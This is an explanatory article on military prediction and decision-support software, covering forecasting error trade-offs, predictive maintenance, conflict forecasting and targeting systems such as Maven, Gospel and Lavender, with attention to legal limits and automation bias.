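# Predictive analytics and autonomous decision-making in modern armed forces

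## What military prediction and decision-support systems are

Military prediction and decision-support systems are computer programs that armed forces use to estimate what is happening, or is likely to happen, and to choose what to do about it. One program estimates when a helicopter gearbox will fail. Another estimates whether a shape in a drone video is a tank, or suggests which road a convoy should take. Some weapons use such programs to attack targets that no person has approved.

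*Predictive analytics* means statistical or machine-learning methods that use past and current data to estimate what is likely to happen or where something is likely to be. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers data and offers assessments, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Civilians use such systems all the time. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places navigation apps and the product suggestions on shopping sites in the same category.

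### Forecasts, recommendations and machines that act

People often confuse forecasts, recommendations and autonomous action. A forecast gives the likelihood of an event, such as a convoy reaching a bridge by dusk. A recommendation proposes an action to a person, such as shelling the bridge at six. An autonomous system shells the bridge itself, without waiting for human approval.

Recommending an action requires more assumptions than making a forecast. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The recommendation depends less on the vehicle than on which guns are in range, what the commander wants to achieve and what stands near the tank. Someone had to build assumptions about all of these into the software.

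Some forecasts rely on physics, such as a calculation of how far an aircraft can fly given its fuel and speed, while others rely on patterns in human behaviour to guess where a convoy is heading, or to guess from the people a man telephones whether he is a fighter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that forecasts of human behaviour lack accurate models and directly observed data, and that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question like what the enemy will do next.

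A machine that acts on its own against targets is an *autonomous weapon*. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, adopt the Red Cross definition: a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. (Government experts meeting in Geneva have been drafting an international definition of their own.)

A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, only the second system goes ahead with an attack. A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore still be an autonomous weapon. Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Robert Grossman, a data scientist, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency,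 count a person as in the loop whenever he or she is part of the process. They also describe a human "near the loop", who can intervene only under certain conditions.

The same equipment can move between categories. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but only when operators have switched that function on. When it is off, the computer advises the operators. A label such as "decision support" therefore describes how people have set up and are using a system more than the program inside it.

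### From firing tables to language models

Armies made calculated predictions long before they had computers. Grossman and Goldman cite the firing tables of the American Civil War, which turned data from test shots into guidance for gunners, and the "Tizzy angle" of the Second World War, a simple rule for steering British fighters towards German bombers that raised the interception rate to about 90% when the bombers' altitude was known. The US Department of Defense has wanted artificial intelligence for command work since at least the 1960s, according to an article in E-International Relations (2022), and in the 1980s its research agency began the decade-long Strategic Computing Initiative, whose aims included programs to help commanders understand a battle. The typical tool of that period was the *expert system*, which applies if-then rules that engineers have written in advance. Patriot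 and Aegis used such systems. Rule-based programs proved hard to maintain once they had too many rules. Machine learning offered a way to avoid this problem, because the computer derives its own rules from examples. The latest addition is large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can summarise reports and answer questions in ordinary language, but write wrong answers as fluently as correct ones.

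### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To build a program that sorts pictures of vehicles, for example, engineers collect many images that people have already labelled "jeep", "truck", "tank" or "none of these". During *training*, the computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's answers match the labels as often as possible. When given a new picture, the trained model returns a score for each label.

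The score reflects how closely the new picture resembles the training pictures with that label. A score of 0.85 for "tank" does not necessarily mean that 85 out of 100 vehicles with that score are tanks. Testers can find the actual proportion only by trying the model on vehicles whose identity they already know. They also need to test it in conditions like those of the war in which it will be used, since models tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data.

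An expert system gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can identify the rule that produced it. Learned models are harder to follow. The ICRC report cautions that they may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs. For an image classifier that nobody updates after testing, similar inputs are probably the greater concern. The same picture will normally get the same score, but a new shadow or camera angle may change the score, and the user may be unable to tell why.

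A score has an effect only when someone connects it to an action, usually by having the surrounding system act when the score crosses a *threshold*. The action may be as small as displaying a red box on an analyst's screen at headquarters, or it may be moving a drone's controls. Grossman and Goldman describe first-person-view drones of the kind Ukraine has used, in which a remote pilot hands control to an image model before Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The model starts from a marked patch of the picture that contains, say, a tank. It scores patches of each later frame for the likelihood that they show the same object, and the drone steers accordingly until it hits or misses.

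Setting a threshold involves a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a case the system wrongly flags, such as a civilian lorry marked as a missile launcher. A *false negative* is a case it wrongly leaves unflagged, such as a real launcher. Suppose a system scores six vehicles filmed by a camera. The three launchers score 0.93, 0.81 and 0.58, and the three lorries score 0.86, 0.62 and 0.30.

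| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged (false positives) | Launchers missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold classifies all six correctly, because one of the lorries scores higher than two of the launchers. Only a better model or better pictures would fix that. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire has reason to prefer a low threshold, while one fighting next to a refugee camp has reason to prefer a high one. Holland Michel expects future tools to adjust the threshold automatically, based on factors such as the time of day or how close friendly forces are.

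### One vehicle in the targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks as a *targeting cycle*, the repeated sequence of finding, identifying, choosing, approving and striking targets and then assessing the result. The American joint manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases: the commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank targets; they work out which weapons would suit; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess what it achieved. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, forces use a quicker sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which the US Army's *ATP 3-60* covers in an appendix.

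In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a long vehicle under a tarpaulin pulling in beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. Rockets have been landing on friendly troops, and the commander has already made mobile launchers the top priority, set out how staff must identify them and named the officers who may approve a strike. The response to the sighting might then proceed as follows.

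| Step | What software may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans the video and flags the vehicle because its "launcher" score crosses the threshold | An analyst opens the flagged clip and decides whether it deserves attention |
| Fix | Combines the video with radar and radio intercepts, and gives a location and a new score | The analyst judges what the vehicle is, looks for contrary signs and can ask for another look |
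| Track | Follows the vehicle between frames and cameras, and predicts where it will go | An operator keeps a sensor on it and checks, after it has passed under a bridge, that it is still the same vehicle |
| Target | Estimates the blast damage, lists the weapons in range and ranks the options | Staff check the target against orders and law; the commander approves, refuses or waits |
| Engage | Formats the fire order and sends it to a battery; may guide the weapon | The crew fires, and somebody watches for reasons to call off the attack |
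| Assess | Compares images from before and after, and estimates the damage | Analysts judge whether the strike hit the right thing and whom it hurt |

Software for most of these jobs already exists. One example is Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system. At the engage step, it sends target data and fire orders to artillery units after a person has approved them, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

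The people in the right-hand column may have weeks or months to prepare a planned attack, while air defence crews have only seconds. *JP 3-60* accepts that forces may know less about an unexpected target before they strike it than about a planned one. It also distinguishes *vetting* from *validation*. In vetting, intelligence agencies help to establish what the target is and how uncertain that identification is. In validation, staff confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use force) and the law of war. Vetting is optional, and its findings do not bind the commander. The manual recommends it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or possible civilian use, because the agencies could not handle every case. That is a sensible use of scarce analysts, but a high confidence score could both put the wrong vehicle on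 the target list and make vetting seem unnecessary.

### What the law asks before the strike

The people who plan, order and carry out the strike must obey *international humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here.

- *Distinction*: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. If the vehicle is a lorry bringing flour to the town bakery, nobody may attack it, whatever it scored.
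- *Proportionality*: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the vehicle is a launcher but forty people are at work in the warehouse, the commander has to weigh their lives against the value of destroying one launcher now.
- *Precaution*: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They might wait until the launcher drives into open country, or pick a smaller warhead.

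Software can inform all three judgements. A program may estimate how far the blast will reach, and a search tool may find the one old report that mentions the warehouse. The ICRC accepts that such help could make attacks more careful. It notes that commanders are obliged to assess the information available to them from all sources, and it doubts that a commander who relied on a single system's output would have met that duty. In its view, a human being must also make the judgement itself and answer for it. A program can estimate that a strike would kill nine people, but a person must decide whether nine is excessive. Traditional damage-estimation tools may also miss people and vehicles that are passing when the weapon lands.

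### How software shapes a decision before anyone approves it

The article in E-International Relations argues that a decision is the output of a process, so it is a mistake to locate it in the moment when the commander says yes. The article compares this process to cooking, where changing an ingredient changes the dinner even if the same person eats it. American doctrine already works this way without machine learning. Planners mark *decision points*, when they expect the commander to have to choose, and set out in a table which events should lead to which course of action. A program that tells the staff when a decision point has arrived strongly influences the choice, even though the program does not make it.

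In the example of the vehicle beside the warehouse, before the commander hears of the vehicle, software has already passed over hours of other footage, labelled the vehicle a "launcher", selected some reports and left out others, and ranked one weapon first. If the summarising tool missed a report from last month that described the warehouse as a food store, the commander, as the human in the loop, would approve the strike in good faith without knowing about the food store.

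Linking these tools together makes errors harder to catch. If one program identifies a threat, a second plans the attack and a third picks the weapon, an error in the first step carries through to the last, with fewer people in between to notice it. Holland Michel argues that the only real decision left to the person at the end of such a chain is whether to trust the system. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, makes that person more likely to trust it.

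Researchers disagree somewhat over how to describe this. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, hold that the way these systems work challenges people's ability to exercise judgement at all. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", since it assumes that the software helps. Holland Michel shares much of the worry but insists that a person who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision. These positions are compatible, because a commander who follows the software's proposal has made a decision and remains answerable for it, even though software selected much of what the commander knew.

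Human staffs also filter and summarise information, and they make mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the mistaken NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a report never reached the briefing, and often can't get a comparable explanation from a learned model. This is why the ICRC wants users to be able to check a model's output against another source and have time to do so.

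## Forecasting equipment failures, supply needs and enemy activity

Military forecasting programs mostly try to predict which machines will break, what supplies units will need, and where the enemy will act. These forecasts differ in the quality of the records they use and in how easily anyone can check them afterwards.

| Forecast | Inputs | Quantity predicted | Action it prompts | Measures of success |
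|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Sensor readings, repair records | Chance that a part will fail within a set period | Inspect the part or replace it early | Share of flags that were right, share of failures caught, cost |
| Supply | Stocks, rate of use, planned operations, state of the roads | Amount a unit will need over the next few days | Order supplies and send them | Gap between forecast and actual use, shortages, wasted deliveries |
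| Enemy activity | Past attacks, imagery, intercepted signals, political and economic data | Chance or scale of violence in a place and period | Send a drone to look, move troops, warn civilians | Match with later events, compared with a simple guess that nothing will change |

### Replacing a part before it breaks

Under reactive maintenance, a mechanic replaces a lorry's tyre when it bursts; under preventive maintenance, every 30,000 miles whatever its condition; and under predictive maintenance, when data suggest that it is near the end of its life. The example comes from *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for the US Congress. A tyre that bursts at speed can wreck the suspension and injure the crew, while replacing tyres on a fixed schedule wastes some that still have months of use.

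Predictive maintenance of a helicopter gearbox might work as follows. Sensors record vibration and temperature in flight, and the ground crew transfers the readings to a computer. A model trained on past readings and repair records estimates the chance that the gearbox will fail within, say, the next month. If the chance crosses a threshold, the software alerts the maintenance crew, who inspect the gearbox, decide whether to replace it, and add their findings to the records.

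The US Army told GAO that sensors on an Apache attack helicopter had detected a fault in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within a few hours. The general in charge of the Army's aviation and missile command said the warning may have saved the aircraft and two lives.

### When acting on a flag pays

Most flags are less dramatic, and many are wrong. Suppose 20 of an air force's 1,000 engines will fail this month without maintenance, and a model flags 50.

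| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the engines the model flags fail, and the model catches 75% of all failures. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are what the system is looking for, is 2% here, so a flagged engine is 15 times as likely to fail as one picked at random. Overall accuracy is a bad guide. This model classifies 960 of the 1,000 engines correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly and catch no failures.

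Whether to act on a flag depends on costs. If the crew replaces a flagged engine, it pays the cost of an early replacement, *C*. If it leaves the engine in place, it runs a 30% risk of paying the full cost of a failure, *F*. Acting pays when

0.3 × *F* > *C*,

or in other words when a failure costs more than about 3.3 times as much as an early replacement. Say an early replacement costs $100,000 and a failure $500,000. Replacing all 50 flagged engines costs $5 million and avoids $7.5 million in failures, a gain of $2.5 million. If a failure cost only $250,000, the same policy would lose $1.25 million. The five failures that the model missed cost the same either way.

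A lower threshold would catch more failures, but usually a smaller share of the flags would be correct. Suppose it produced 150 flags and caught 19 failures. The extra 100 replacements would cost $10 million and prevent four more failures, saving $2 million. The decision to lower the threshold should depend on the share of extra flags that are correct, which here is only 4%. If a failure is likely to kill a crew, even a 4% chance may justify replacing the engine.

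Inspecting the 50 engines first can cost less than replacing them all. If mechanics can check an engine for $10,000 and reliably find the fault, the inspections cost $500,000 and replacing the 15 bad engines costs $1.5 million. This still avoids $7.5 million in failures and uses 15 spare engines instead of 50.

### What the US services have achieved

The US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapons, and it first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any of the weapon systems it reviewed, which did not include the F-35 or drones. By then the Army had equipped all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the technology, but it did not regularly use the forecasts to replace parts or put off scheduled work on any of its aircraft. Some Army officials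 still considered the approach somewhat experimental.

The services did report successes. The Army credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents and avoiding $215 million in Black Hawk costs over six years. The Marine Corps reported 32% less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that they had avoided 29 emergency landings by finding and replacing cracked or contaminated bearings on helicopters such as the H-1. Air Force officials estimated savings of $5 million on ten B-1 bombers over two years.

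All of these figures come from the services themselves. An avoided cost is the difference between the actual cost and an estimate of what it would have been otherwise. GAO found that only the Navy had metrics designed to show the effect of predictive maintenance, and Army aviation officials acknowledged that they could not demonstrate cause and effect. The bearings are better evidence because a mechanic can see the crack in a removed bearing. When a removed part looks sound, it is harder to tell whether the prediction was right, because the part might have failed the following week or lasted for years.

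The Navy also reported that in-flight episodes in which pilots were impaired, for instance by too little oxygen, fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive tool for its F/A-18 jets in 2019. Such episodes had risen from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. The tool may well account for much of the fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other fixes made in the same years as a cause.

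Crews also have to trust the prompts. In the Navy's first shipboard demonstration, the crew did not act on them, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, the crew acted on prompts more often in a second demonstration on the same ship. Officials from all four services told GAO that overworked mechanics hesitate to spend time on something that has not broken yet. One airline claims that more than 95% of its prompts are valid. A mechanic would understandably trust those more than prompts that are right 30% of the time, even if acting on both makes financial sense.

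Replacing parts early initially increases demand for spares, and the services had set their stocks for a system that used fewer. When GAO's auditors visited, Air Force officials had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker aircraft. The Navy also had difficulty sending data ashore, because it had gone from one sensor reading an hour to one a second and its ships had limited bandwidth.

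GAO made 16 recommendations, and its follow-up shows that the services had carried out nine of them by January 2026. All four services have now named an office to lead predictive maintenance. In eight of the recommendations, GAO asked for metrics or regular monitoring of results, and only two of those are complete, both by the Navy. The Army expected to work out its metrics in 2027. The US military has plausible examples of predictive maintenance working, but without fuller measurement it still can't say how well it works across the force.

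### Keeping the guns supplied

An artillery unit's demand for shells should be easier to forecast than a gearbox failure, which has physical causes, because demand depends mainly on when the unit's own commanders order it to fire, and the army already knows much of its own plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use the resupply of US Army artillery and missile units as one of their two case studies, partly because Maven has made targeting faster. If guns fire sooner and more often, they use up their stocks sooner.

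Army doctrine divides the work into four steps:

1. Planners forecast how much ammunition the units will need, based on the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation.
2. They collect reports of what each unit holds and has fired, along with its expected needs over the next 24 to 72 hours.
3. They check those figures, find out what the depots can supply and submit an order.
4. They plan the delivery, which means finding lorries and crews, choosing a route and coordinating with every commander whose area the convoy will cross.

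People now do much of this by voice, email and chat. The unit reports in the second step have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven, which already holds the planned targets, to take in data on stocks, transport and road conditions. The software could then continuously update a draft order for a commander to review and send, and produce a delivery plan in minutes. The Army already has a project to improve the unit reports, and its engineers are developing maps of routes and the threats to them.

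A hypothetical example shows why fresh data matter. A battery reports 600 shells and expects to fire 250 a day, so it has enough for 2.4 days. A convoy takes two days to arrive, so the planner appears to have about ten hours to send it. But if the report is a day old and the battery has fired as expected since then, it has only 350 shells left, enough for 1.4 days. Even a convoy sent immediately would arrive after the shells run out, and a better forecasting formula would not have prevented this.

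This fits the study's main finding that access to data is a bigger obstacle than software. Parcel companies such as UPS and FedEx already run programs that assign packages to vehicles and revise the plan as new orders arrive. They can because they hold current information about their vehicles, warehouses and workers in one place. The Army's equivalent information is spread across depots, transport companies and artillery units, often in spreadsheets and slides. The people who keep it may be reluctant to share it, some because they worry that others will misread it or find errors. About 20 years ago a Pentagon review identified the problem of isolated data. Since then the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of its units, but has made little progress on sharing data about ammunition stocks, lorries and drivers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete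 Hegseth ordered every part of the department to open up its data.

The finding is persuasive, but it rests on the authors' knowledge of the process, not on a trial. The proposed system does not exist, so no gain has been measured. The study also acknowledges that parcel companies don't have to plan around ambushes and destroyed bridges. A proper test would compare forecast with actual use, and count how often units ran short and how many lorries carried ammunition that nobody needed.

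### Forecasting attacks and wars

An intelligence officer who wants to know whether the enemy will attack a district next week might start with three kinds of evidence. Records of past attacks show the district's usual level of violence. Satellite images may reveal more vehicles at a depot than last week. Intercepted signals may show that radio traffic has risen or suddenly stopped. Software can turn each of these into a number, compare it with the normal range and combine the results into a probability of attack. If the probability is high enough, the officer can ask for more troops or send a drone to look.

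Armed forces seldom publish accuracy scores for such tools. Much of the best public evidence comes from peace researchers, who use open data to forecast wars and record their forecasts before the events take place. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, issues monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, of how many people will die in fighting that involves a state. Researchers at Uppsala record deadly events and their locations, and the VIEWS team adds up the deaths for each country and month. For Africa and the Middle East, the team also does this for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Its models combine these figures with data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. Governments and UN bodies want such forecasts to help them prevent conflicts from escalating or soften the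 consequences. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the second aim as more realistic.

Past violence is the most useful input for forecasting conflict. Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, explains that political institutions and economic conditions help little in predicting next month's violence because they usually change slowly and researchers often measure them only over years. Recent deaths change quickly and may also reflect things nobody has measured, such as a collapsing ceasefire. Von der Maase built a neural network that uses only past deaths, treating the monthly maps of violence like the frames of a film and predicting the next ones. He reports that it outperformed earlier systems in tests on three years of data kept out of its training.

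PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Because wars tend to continue, reusing the previous year's list might have been about as accurate, but PRIO does not give that comparison.

In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams tried to predict changes in the number of conflict deaths. A model that always predicted no change beat most of them on common measures, according to Hegre and colleagues. For the next competition, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. As of February 2025, PRIO ranked a benchmark model supplied by VIEWS, the organiser, first at both the country and local levels, even though the teams had access to about 100 variables at each level and some used elaborate machine learning. Those results were interim, and one year of war is a small sample.

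VIEWS predicted 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, although researchers had already recorded 59,600 in 2025 before the year ended. PRIO explains that the model allows for the possibility that the war ends, and that its forecasts tend to be too low. The forecast is also an average, which can hide what a planner most needs to know. Two districts might each have a forecast of 1.2 deaths, one because one or two people will almost certainly die there, and the other because it has a 1% chance of a massacre that kills 120. For this reason, entrants in the latest competition were asked to forecast a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

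### Why enemies are harder to forecast than engines

Violence is rare in most places. Hegre and colleagues found no deaths in 87% of their monthly records for countries and 99% of those for individual map squares. New outbreaks in peaceful places are rarer still, and even sophisticated models tend to miss them.

When an event is rare enough, even a decent model's warnings will mostly be false alarms. The engine model caught 75% of failures and wrongly flagged 35 of 980 sound engines, or about 3.6%. Suppose an attack model has the same two rates, and that 20 of 20,000 districts will see an attack this month. It would catch 15 attacks but also flag about 714 quiet districts, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A mechanic might inspect 50 engines in a month, but no army can reinforce more than 700 districts on the chance of stopping 15 attacks.

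Real forecasts show a milder form of the problem even where fighting is common. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, where VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares. Only seven squares reached that level, so at most seven of the 19 predictions were right. The forecast map resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's violence, as one would expect from a model that relies on past violence and has little other information about where the next attack will happen. The paper's own method predicted eight such squares, but a single border region can't settle which method is better.

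Such a model also forecasts poorly when people change their behaviour. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes forecasts that began in January 2015. In February the Nigerian army launched an offensive against the jihadist group Boko Haram and violence in the north-east fell, but the model went on predicting conflict there. Meanwhile, it failed to predict the fighting that spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. The paper argues that the misses are the more serious error, because a false alarm may still mark a place where the danger was real. That is reasonable for an aid agency deciding where to store tents, but false alarms also matter to a commander, because moving a company to the wrong valley leaves another one unguarded.

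Short-term forecasts face a related problem, because a lull in violence may mean that the fighting is dying down or that one side is preparing. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) tests language models on predicting, from 60 days of data, whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed 130% of the recent level. Of its 310 main test cases, 116 contain a misleading dip in violence shortly before the forecast period.

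An enemy can also create the lull deliberately. Deception is not a problem when forecasting gearbox failures, but a commander who suspects that the other side is counting his vehicles and radio calls can park under trees, keep the radios silent and send a noisy column elsewhere. The patterns that the model learned from last year's attacks may then produce misleading forecasts. The Nigerian case is not evidence of this, since Boko Haram was responding to an offensive rather than a forecast, and the published VIEWS scores do not test it. How far deception would degrade a military forecasting tool is not publicly known.

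Acting on a forecast of enemy activity makes its accuracy harder to judge. If a model predicts an ambush at a bridge, the army sends a patrol, and nothing happens, the army can't tell whether the patrol deterred the attackers or there were never any attackers. A mechanic, by contrast, can check a predicted bearing failure by looking for a crack. The army could test its ambush forecasts only by leaving some predicted targets unguarded and comparing the results, which few commanders would agree to do.

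## Software that proposes targets and plans

Even with a forecast that rockets will probably come from a certain district next week, a commander has to work out what to hit, with which weapon and in what order. Some decision-support systems do part of that work by marking possible targets on an officer's screen, listing the weapons that could reach each one, or drafting a plan for a whole day of air strikes.

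### From many data feeds to one proposal

Armed forces collect far more images and signals than their analysts can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The data also arrive in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing them.

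Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software that uses six functions to deal with this problem. With the vehicle under the tarpaulin, those functions might work like this.

| Function | What the software does | With the vehicle beside the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in images, signals, reports and orders, and links those about the same thing | Attaches the drone video, a radar track and an old report on the warehouse to one point on the map |
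| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's job | Shows an artillery officer a likely launcher, its priority and the units best placed to hit it |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and working steps | The officer adds a panel of civilian buildings nearby |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Writes the fire order in the required format |
| Share | Gives other users the same picture, minus anything they may not see | Sends an ally the location but withholds the radio intercept |
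| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | Passes the order to the artillery's own computers, so nobody retypes the coordinates |

CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of its Maven software, a user picks a target the software has detected and compares the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank these options, and the "generate" function produces the proposal.

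Any such ranking needs a rule for trading one factor against another. Suppose a battery could hit the vehicle in 4 minutes with a warhead that endangers people within 50 metres, and a drone could hit it in 12 minutes with a warhead that endangers people within 10 metres. Ranked by time alone, the battery comes first. If the software adds a quarter of a minute for each metre of danger radius, the battery scores 4 + 12.5 = 16.5 and the drone 12 + 2.5 = 14.5, so the drone ranks first because its score is lower. If the software adds only a tenth of a minute per metre, the battery ranks first again, with 9 against 13. The person who sets that number, who may never have met the commander, makes part of the commander's decision in advance.

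### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to bring AI to the US armed forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The platform that grew out of the project, Maven Smart System, puts data from many sources on one map, marks objects that image models have detected, and lets a user go from a detection to ordering a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to involve eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding the platform data from 179 sources.

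The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the test "did not go especially well", though Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said it had shown "the art of the possible". Soldiers and engineers kept developing the system together in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the subject of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). By 2022 it was central to how the corps chose targets. By 2025 it had 20,000 active users across the US military, and by early 2026 every combatant command, the highest level of US operational headquarters, held licences.

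Palantir, Maven's supplier, claims that the number of users has doubled every six months, and CSIS extrapolates from that claim to about 80,000 users by 2026. The Pentagon is clearly committed to the system. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a "program of record", with its own place in the budget, and American forces used it in that year's strikes on Iran.

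The numbers of users and licences measure adoption. The usual evidence that Maven improves targeting is that 20 people in 2022 did work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS instead dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment it quotes, the corps used a cell of roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

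The comparison measures how many people it takes to reach a given level of targeting performance, but the headcounts are only roughly comparable. Twenty people sat in the new cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the old one. A like-for-like count would add the engineers who maintain Maven and any analysts elsewhere who check its labels. The 2003 staff were also fighting a war, with less advanced drones, networks and computers, while the corps was on an exercise two decades later.

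The headcount also does not measure how many of the proposed targets were correctly identified, or how many civilians would have died in the strikes. If a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, each person has a hundred times as many to check. Software that removes clerical work may leave enough time for that, and an army short of analysts would welcome even a tenth of the claimed reduction in staff. But to know whether its targeting had improved, a force would also have to count wrong targets.

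### Delta, Gospel and Lavender

Other armed forces use software for similar purposes, and some, including India's, are developing it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Ukraine's Delta with Israel's Gospel and Lavender because all three gather and sift intelligence, mostly for targeting, but they note that the systems differ substantially.

Delta is mainly a shared map. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian group of volunteer drone specialists, and the government formally approved it for the country's forces in February 2023. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from observers, and soldiers can open it on a laptop, tablet or phone. When one unit marks a Russian vehicle, others can see it and a nearby artillery commander can decide whether to fire. Of the six functions, Delta is strongest at ingesting and sharing. A shared map can spread a mistake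 quickly, because everyone sees the same wrong marker.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine now produced 100 in a day, half of which Israel attacked. In November 2023 the military said that Gospel gives an intelligence analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is for it to match the analyst's own identification completely. A complete match would be reassuring if the analyst identified the target independently, but an analyst who saw the recommendation first might simply have accepted it.

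Lavender concerns people, and accounts of it conflict. For *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system that rated residents by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage marked as many as 37,000. They said intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, after which the army authorised wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

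The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. The military said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

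Part of this disagreement may be about wording, since a program that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list of names. The disagreement over review is more serious. The military described what its directives require and the officers described what they say they did, so both accounts could be true if staff ignored the directives. Six insiders with similar stories are substantial evidence, although they are anonymous and outsiders can't check the sample. The military gave no error rate or review time of its own to contradict theirs.

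If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, the list wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The number of people listed who were not lawful targets may be higher, because the reported check tested for affiliation with Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians there, so a person could have ties to it without being a lawful target.

### Planning a day of air strikes

Once a force has a list of targets, it must decide which aircraft will attack them, with what weapons and when. Under American doctrine, forces make these decisions for planned targets through the *joint air tasking cycle*, which begins 72 hours before the day of flying. A new cycle starts each day, so several run at once. The timings date from the Vietnam War.

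| Stage | Hours before flying begins | Result | What software might add, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The air commander's directive | Outside their study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked list of targets | One current record in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Choosing weapons, then allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | A master plan of attack | Data for the people who choose weapons; a draft schedule within minutes |
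| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, with airspace rules and special instructions | Nearly automatic drafting, leaving time for review |
| Flying | 0 to 24 hours after the start | The missions | Existing tools already help |
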